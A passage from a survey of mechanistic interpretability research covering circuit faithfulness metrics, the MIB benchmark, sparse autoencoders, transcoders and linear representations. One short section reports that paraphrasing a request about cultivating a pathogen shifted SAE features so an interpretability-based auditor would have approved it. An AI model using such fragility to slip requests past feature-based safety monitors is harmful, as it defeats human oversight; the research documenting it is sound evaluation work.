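| What to patch | A unit's whole output (a node), what it sends to one later unit (an edge), or a complete route from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the activation from another input, or the result of adding noise |
| Positions | Every token, or only those the circuit specifies |
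| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a damaged one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Researchers also choose how to measure the output, for example by logits, probabilities or the share of correct answers.

The replacement value can change how much of the task the circuit has to perform. The comparison sentences all need a name at the end, so averages over them preserve that information, and the circuit only has to select between Mary and John. Zeros remove the information, so the circuit must also determine that a name comes next. As with SHAP's missing features, neither option is wrong, but researchers can use them to answer different questions.

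Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit under several of these choices. Patching edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, as did patching every token position. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. The test that matched this description most closely gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the model's did.

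The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On some individual sentences the circuit's score reached tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

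Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled directly from a program, so the correct circuit is known. One of them computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". It has a connection that carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the calculation, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the second test. An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods had used zeros to define the correct circuit but activations from other inputs to search for it, and none of the methods fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three recovered it perfectly.

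These results show that the score depends on more than the circuit, but Wang and colleagues may still be right about what the name movers do.

### New sentences and formal tests

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on sentences that its algorithm should not be able to solve. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so an algorithm that drops repeated names has nothing left to output. Another version mentions Mary three times.

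| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperformed the model because of how the test works. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the heads that detect repetition. The test replaces the corresponding routes from all other words, including the second "Mary", with averages. The circuit therefore detects only the repeated "John", and it always suppresses that name, which is the wrong answer. The full model detects both repetitions, and its prediction is less certain.

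When Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new sentences, they again found all 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 edges for each extra "Mary". The new circuits recovered about 77% of the model's performance. So the heads generalised well, but the score and the three-step algorithm used to explain the model's behaviour did not. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports a ratio far above 1, at 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m.

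Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers added at random.

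Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, and so did a GPT-2 circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. A circuit for repeating patterns such as "ABABA", found in a toy model, failed only the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the year circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

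Equivalence is a strict standard. A circuit that recovered 87% of the model's logit difference on every sentence would score below the model every time and fail the test completely, though many researchers would be pleased with it. In an easier test, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The finding that these heads matter for the task therefore still holds, but the claim that they form a complete mechanism with no unnecessary parts does not.

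### Variation between runs

Newer methods automate the search. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once, by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's sensitivity to it. EAP-IG, a refinement, averages the sensitivity over several steps between the two inputs. Both methods then keep the edges with the largest average scores.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample and asked how much it would change with a different sample. They measured the overlap of two sets of edges, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

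J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Méloux and colleagues redrew the data at random 100 times and repeated the circuit search each time, across three language models and three tasks. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, which is about the overlap between two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges (72 / 128). Some of this variation comes from the models themselves. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied between inputs by about half its average size. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) often varied by more than their average.

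Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the year task, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits looked equally good, since each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the inputs, but the overlap between the most typical circuit and the other five ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. On the IOI task the overlap fell to 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

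A particular list of edges from a single run is not a reliable finding here. Several different circuits might explain the behaviour equally well, or the methods might be noisy. Méloux and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, showed that some of this variance is noise. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the output's sensitivity to it is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity and gives the edge a score of 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change by the sensitivity within each step and adds the results, which gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4. With this correction, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

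They also explained many of the extreme scores on single sentences. On one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges had a ratio within 0.267 of the ideal value of 1, but for some larger circuits the ratio was off by about 80. Extreme scores mostly occurred where the model itself gave the two answers nearly equal probability, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences, so the score was at fault rather than the circuit.

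Sentence templates are a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence, and the circuits clustered by template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they formed two groups that shared almost no edges. In one case, patching a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour a singular verb in another, so the circuit's effect did not generalise. Méloux and colleagues' averages suggest the opposite, since paraphrasing gave their most stable circuits, with an overlap of 0.799. But they averaged over a whole dataset before choosing edges, and they did not paraphrase the agreement task, which may account for part of the difference.

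A method can also be designed for stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between 40 runs with different random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet classes. Changing the seed is a milder test than redrawing the data, and a method that returned the same wrong circuit every time would still score a perfect 1.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With so many choices open, a new method could look better than an old one just because its inventors had tested it differently. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, April 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes most of these choices. Its four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Its five models are GPT-2 small, three newer language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a small model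 that the team trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Every input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs to patch from. Entrants develop methods on public data, and the organisers score them on a private test set.

One track compares methods for finding circuits. Its faithfulness score is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. If m is 4 for the network, −2 with everything patched and 2.5 for the circuit, then f is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75.

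Because larger circuits usually score higher, MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. It calculates two numbers from the curve, since researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. If f were 0.7 for half the range of sizes and 1.3 for the other half, CPR would be 1, which looks ideal, but CMD would be 0.3.

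EAP-IG did best overall. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen edges. Methods that select whole nodes did much worse, partly because selecting a node counts as selecting all of its outgoing edges.

The other track asks where a model stores a named variable, such as the position of the right answer among four choices. Entrants submit a featuriser, which translates activations into new coordinates, and say which coordinates hold the variable. This is the alignment map of causal abstraction, and for most tasks the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A further dataset, RAVEL, tests whether a method can change one fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing the others. These are the average scores over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B, in percent:

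| Method | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carrying a 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE entries | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 53 | 62 | 37 |
| Whole activation vector | 46 | 53 | 35 |

DAS had an advantage because it learns its coordinates from examples of the variable. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is fairer because the same procedure selected the coordinates for both. SAE entries were generally no better than raw neurons, even though researchers had adopted SAEs because they considered neurons poor units of explanation. The result applies to publicly available SAEs and to variables researchers had named in advance. It is weaker evidence about using SAEs to discover concepts nobody has thought to look for.

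Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. They needed common data and a common score to show that a popular tool performed worse than a simple baseline.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams.

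Three of the teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another discarded edges whose effect changed from positive to negative when it resampled the data, an instability like the one Méloux and colleagues had measured. This team's CMD equalled or beat EAP-IG's on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The third scored complete paths through the network. Its CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, a weakness that tests on GPT-2 alone would not have revealed.

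One team entered the variable track, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. On RAVEL in Llama, the simpler version raised the average score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. The more complex version did about as well. On the variable for carrying a 1, the simpler version scored 53 and ordinary DAS scored 54.

### Testing the benchmark

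MIB's scores also depend on its own choices, including how much weight it gives to circuits of different sizes. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to half of the edges, and only the complete network scores 1. The area between the curve and 1 is then 0.5 for the lower half of the range and 0.25 for the upper half, a total of 0.75, which is what random circuits score on several tasks. Circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer cover only a hundredth of the range, so a method could do badly on these small circuits, the ones people have some hope of understanding, and its score would hardly change.

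The replacement value also affects how methods rank. MIB scores circuits by patching in activations from counterfactual inputs, and methods that use the same patching to find circuits do better, as Mueller and colleagues expected. The model with a known circuit provides an independent check, in which a method's score is the probability that it ranks an edge in the true circuit above one outside it, with 1 being perfect.

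| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with counterfactual inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

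EAP with averages scores poorly on GPT-2 but finds the known circuit slightly better than EAP with counterfactual inputs. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it used fewer examples, and that testing edges one at a time can miss how they interact. One small model isn't enough to decide which ranking to trust, but these results show that a good CMD doesn't prove a method has found the right edges.

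CPR has a different problem, which is that it rewards circuits for favouring the correct answer more strongly than the model does. A value of 2.43 means that, on average over the circuit sizes, the circuits favoured it more than twice as strongly. Miller and colleagues treated such ratios as a warning, and Nainani and colleagues traced theirs to an artefact of the test. Rewarding high ratios is reasonable if the goal is to find components that help with a task, but not if it is to learn how the model behaves.

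As the previous section discussed, a sufficiently flexible map can make any algorithm appear to fit, and this concern applies to the non-linear featurisers. MIB has some protection against it. The private IOI test uses names and objects absent from the public data, which should expose a featuriser that has memorised examples. On RAVEL, half of the interventions should leave the answer unchanged, so a featuriser that overwrites everything about a city scores badly. The failure on carrying is also mildly reassuring, because a map that could fit anything should have fitted carrying too. But the team did not submit the more complex version of its featuriser for that task, and Sutter and colleagues later fitted both plausible and impossible carries to the same model.

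None of these safeguards shows whether the model uses the variable or the featuriser has learned to compute it. Arad and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for more controls. The track's baselines do not include a network with random weights or a deliberately absurd variable, the checks that exposed false results in causal abstraction. The organisers could not easily add these checks on their own, because teams submit a featuriser they have already trained. To test whether the same training would also have succeeded on a random network or an absurd variable, the organisers would need the training code or a second featuriser trained on one of these.

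## Sparse autoencoders as a general-purpose tool

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were no better than raw neurons for locating named variables. This was disappointing because SAEs were the main tool of what Sharkey calls the field's second wave.

### Superposition and the training objective

The case for SAEs starts from the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. With two neurons, for example, a network could store three concepts along directions 120° apart:

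d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its value has no single meaning. The arrangement works well only if few concepts are active at once. If d₁ and d₂ are both active, they add up to (0.5, 0.87), and measuring along either direction gives 0.5 instead of 1.

An SAE tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from the list:

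z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, which researchers call a feature or a latent, and the matching number in z is its strength on this input. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths in z, weighted by λ. In the example, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃ gives the same activation as d₂ alone. The longer sum adds 4λ to the loss and the single entry adds only λ, so training pushes z toward the single entry.

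The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If one feature fits an activation exactly at strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero (TopK), or by learning a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

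A second side effect, absorption, is harder to remove. The word "short", for example, could activate both a feature for words that start with S and a feature for "short" itself, but training rewards sparsity and so favors activating only the second. As Barez and colleagues describe, the general feature then doesn't activate on "short", which makes it an unreliable detector of the concept it seems to represent.

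### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses a new set of ten random passages and four chosen because they activate the feature. A model that always predicted "inactive" would usually be right about the ten random passages, so even a useless description could score around 0.7.

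The procedure also considers only what activates a feature. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that a network might have a variable that counts the steps of an internal process. This variable could be very important even if the text that activates it has no recognisable pattern. The essay accepts that many features are linear directions, but doubts that a large enough catalogue of individually understandable features would fully describe a model.

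### One dictionary, many uses

In September 2023 a group led by Hoagy Cunningham reported using SAEs to find interpretable features in small language models, and researchers at Anthropic did the same in October. The features included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to 34 million entries, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4.

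Researchers originally used SAEs to find concepts, but a feature is also a direction they can manipulate. To steer a model, they fix one number in z at a high value, decode the altered list, add back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and let the model continue. In 2024, other researchers used features as the units of circuits, which helped them stop a classifier from relying on gender to predict people's professions. Others used features as inputs to probes or to try to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

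Few of these groups had to train their own dictionaries. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and another group published Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. The website Neuronpedia hosts labelled features, and there are open-source libraries for training SAEs. A researcher with one graphics card could therefore start from a labelled dictionary and compare results with others who used the same one.

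The teams that improved SAEs mostly judged them by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, which they could measure without knowing a model's real concepts. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE could score perfectly on this measure without teaching anyone anything about the model. If its size were unlimited, it could store every activation separately and reconstruct each one with a single active entry.

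### Probing for known concepts

If a dictionary already has a feature for the concept a probe is looking for, the probe should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared it with five standard types of classifier trained on the raw activations.

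Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who chooses a method using validation data and only then sees its score on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the scores. Picking the best result on the test data would have favoured adding SAE probes, because any added method gives another chance of a lucky score.

With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve the average score when training data were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, they did worse than logistic regression, the simplest baseline.

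They often did worse on unfamiliar data too. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a 0.99 probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, that probability fell to 0.64, because the feature hardly responded to the phrase in other languages. It detected the English phrase more than the concept of a living room.

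Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues later showed how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks when they used features from every token in a prompt and the baselines used only the last token. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that also used the whole prompt, and allowed both SAE probes and baselines to use either the last token or the whole prompt. It was 2.2% when both used only the last token.

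In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes outperformed probes built on SAE features, particularly on kinds of request absent from the training data. As a result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, an early example of the laboratories' turn to pragmatic goals. The decision was significant because the same team had published Gemma Scope.

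### Steering and the quality of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested how well SAEs and other methods could detect 500 concepts per layer in Gemma 2 models and make the models write about them. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, so each one had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short texts written mostly by language models.

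For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. A method cannot score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

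| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. This simple method was the best detector and also steered better than SAEs. However, SAEs steered better than linear probes, so the results are more mixed than the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", suggests.

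The last two rows separate the effect of the dictionary from that of its labels. When the researchers ignored the features' labels and chose features using the labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Misleading labels therefore caused much of the poor detection score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

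In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

This is good evidence that some SAE features can steer a model effectively. It is weaker evidence about the average feature, because the method keeps only features that match a tag well and seem likely to affect the output. The topics were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, so a fixed strength in AxBench cannot explain the improvement. Both results fit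 the view that the public labels made SAEs look worse than they were.

### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench extended the comparison to SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures, including reconstruction, interpretability, absorption and how well researchers could remove one concept without affecting others. They did not combine the measures into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

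Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones can hold general concepts. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but separated concepts much better. With most designs, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but made individual concepts harder to isolate. Anyone who compared designs only by reconstruction could therefore have chosen a design that separated concepts less well. Methods without SAEs still did better on several of the tasks.

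David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later tested its measures and recommended that researchers stop using two of them (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse. Spurious correlation removal deletes features tied to an unwanted cue, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training progressed, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. When the tests deleted 50 features, changing only the random seed made the targeted probe perturbation score vary by 23% of its average.

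The other measures were also poor at detecting the small differences that developers usually compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant scored best in each training run. Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable measure of quality was a version of probing that used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

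### Different seeds and random baselines

The practical comparisons do not establish whether a dictionary contains the concepts a model really uses. If it did, training a second SAE on the same activations should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. Only 30% of features were shared between seeds for dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. They found similar instability in three models and several SAE designs, and concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of a model's features. Barez and colleagues add that frequent features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)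 likewise concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the correct features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these three closely matched only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in real text are, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common ones.

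TopK's success on artificial data is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK dictionaries depended more on the random seed than dictionaries from the standard design did. A method that reliably recovered a model's true features would find the same ones with every seed, so real activations probably differ from the artificial data in ways that matter.

Korznikov and colleagues then built null models by restricting what an SAE could learn. One version froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's weights at theirs. A third let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. In the main comparison on real language models, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

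We therefore cannot conclude from these scores that an SAE has found meaningful directions. But the restricted SAEs had still learned something. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value has a component perpendicular to that value that is 0.6 times its length, so training could still change it considerably. In the other versions, either the encoder or the decoder could still learn.

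Thomas Heap and colleagues had tried the opposite null model in 2025, training ordinary SAEs on transformers with random weights. According to Ladner and Althoff's summary in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the features' automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. This is likely because even a random network's activations depend on which words it has read, so an SAE can find features for particular words. Descriptions of those features may be accurate without revealing anything the model learned. As with saliency maps, a convincing explanation can come mostly from the structure of the input.

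### The case for discovery

Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that the critics had tested SAEs on the wrong tasks, because SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A researcher who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a probe or compute a difference in means. Training an SAE doesn't require these examples, so researchers can use one to find candidate concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

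This is a good answer to the probing study, AxBench and DeepMind's safety task, which all started from a named concept. On this view, their results are expected, since a method that sees labelled examples should beat one that doesn't.

Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments support the argument. While examining a feature that responded to ungrammatical text, they noticed that many ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were labelled as correct. Using another feature, they discovered that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended with a full stop more often than the human texts. They later found that logistic regression could have revealed both problems. This weakens any claim that SAEs were necessary, though the researchers first noticed the problems through SAE features.

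The argument is a weaker reply to the results on seeds and random baselines, which concern what the dictionary contains. How much those results matter depends on how someone uses the features. If a researcher treats a feature as a lead and checks it by other means, it matters little that another seed would have given different leads. But a safety auditor who wants to confirm that no feature is dangerous needs a complete list of features, and two SAEs that share 30% of their features cannot both provide one.

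### Whether concentration delayed the comparisons

In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies reporting that SAEs did not help with a practical task. By then, researchers had published eight notable versions of the SAE design in about 14 months. Linear probes and prompting are older than SAEs, so both were available as baselines throughout. The DeepMind researcher observed in the essay that finding linear features had "quickly become the dominant paradigm", with much of the field's talent and resources committed to it.

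The delay seems to have come mainly from how researchers measured progress. Reconstruction scores kept improving, and a team could publish an SAE with a better score without showing that it was more useful than a probe for any purpose. In this respect the shared tool hindered the field, because its scores did not reveal a problem that a simple comparison with a probe could.

The shared dictionaries also made the comparisons much easier. AxBench and the probing study both used Gemma Scope, and AxBench appeared within about six months of Gemma Scope's release. If every group had trained private SAEs for its own task, critics would have had to rebuild each one, and defenders could have blamed a bad result on poor training. Many of the critics had also helped build the tool. Neel Nanda, for example, led DeepMind's team and was a senior author of both the probing study and SAEBench.

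Concentrating on sparse autoencoders probably delayed comparisons with baselines by about a year, but then made them faster and more convincing. Researchers could have tested baselines while publishing dictionaries, which would have kept this benefit and avoided most of the delay.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one point in a network but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder approximates the calculation done by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block in each layer that processes tokens one at a time. It takes the MLP's input and uses a few active features to predict the output. Researchers can then follow how features in one layer affect features in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of all later MLPs, which makes the circuits simpler.

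In 2025, Anthropic built replacement models by substituting cross-layer transcoders for every MLP in a model. According to Barez and colleagues, a replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can make a replacement match the original exactly on one prompt by adding a correction at each layer and copying the original's attention patterns, but the resulting circuit does not explain those patterns.

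The method also takes a lot of compute. Each layer needs a separate decoder for its own MLP and every later one, so a 26-layer model needs 351 decoders. Training a set for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours on H100 processors. Barez and colleagues found few published applications, which they attributed to the difficulty of training and using these transcoders.

### Paraphrased inputs

Ladner and Althoff tested how much rewording a sentence changes which SAE and transcoder features are most active. They compared the 20 most active features before and after three kinds of change: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the important words before a chosen target word, and having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits.

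| Model | Tool | One synonym | Many synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

These figures are averages over each model's layers. For Gemma's SAE, 0.78 corresponds to keeping 17 or 18 of the 20 features, and 0.54 to keeping about 14. The figures come from searches for damaging paraphrases, and paraphrases the searches missed could reduce the overlap further. Transcoders were more stable than SAEs on GPT-2 but less stable on Gemma.

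Ladner and Althoff illustrate the risk with a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a small wording change, the most active features were about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have approved the request.

The overlap alone doesn't show that the tool is at fault. Ladner and Althoff stress that the model may also process a paraphrase differently, in which case a faithful description should change too. In their tests, replacing a single word changed the model's predicted next token 21% of the time. Many features also respond to particular words, so it is reasonable to lose them after a full rephrasing. The results are more worrying for an auditor who treats the list of active features as the meaning of a request than for a researcher studying one exact input.

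To remedy this, they retrained the SAE to stay close to the model for every input in a region around each sentence. They used formal verification to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error across that region. On one layer of GPT-2, retraining lowered this limit by about 90% and left an average of only 13.9 features active. But it hardly improved the overlap. They could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features, which they attribute to the fragility of GPT-2 itself. If they are right, better SAEs alone cannot solve the problem.

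### The position in late 2026

SAEs remain a standard tool for exploring what a model represents. DeepMind's researchers released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models, even after DeepMind changed its priorities. But expectations for SAEs have narrowed. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one workable way of dividing up activations, to report how many features recur across seeds, and to check by intervention that a feature has the effect its label implies. They suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable for concepts that researchers can name in advance.

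## Linear and tensor product accounts of how networks store information

Sparse autoencoders work as intended only if a model's activations are sums of a few directions. Probes and steering rely on similar assumptions, so if networks store information in some other way, all three methods can fail in the same cases.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that early language models assigned to words. In 2013 researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". The term "linear representation hypothesis" caught on much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In a common formulation, an activation vector is

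h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ,

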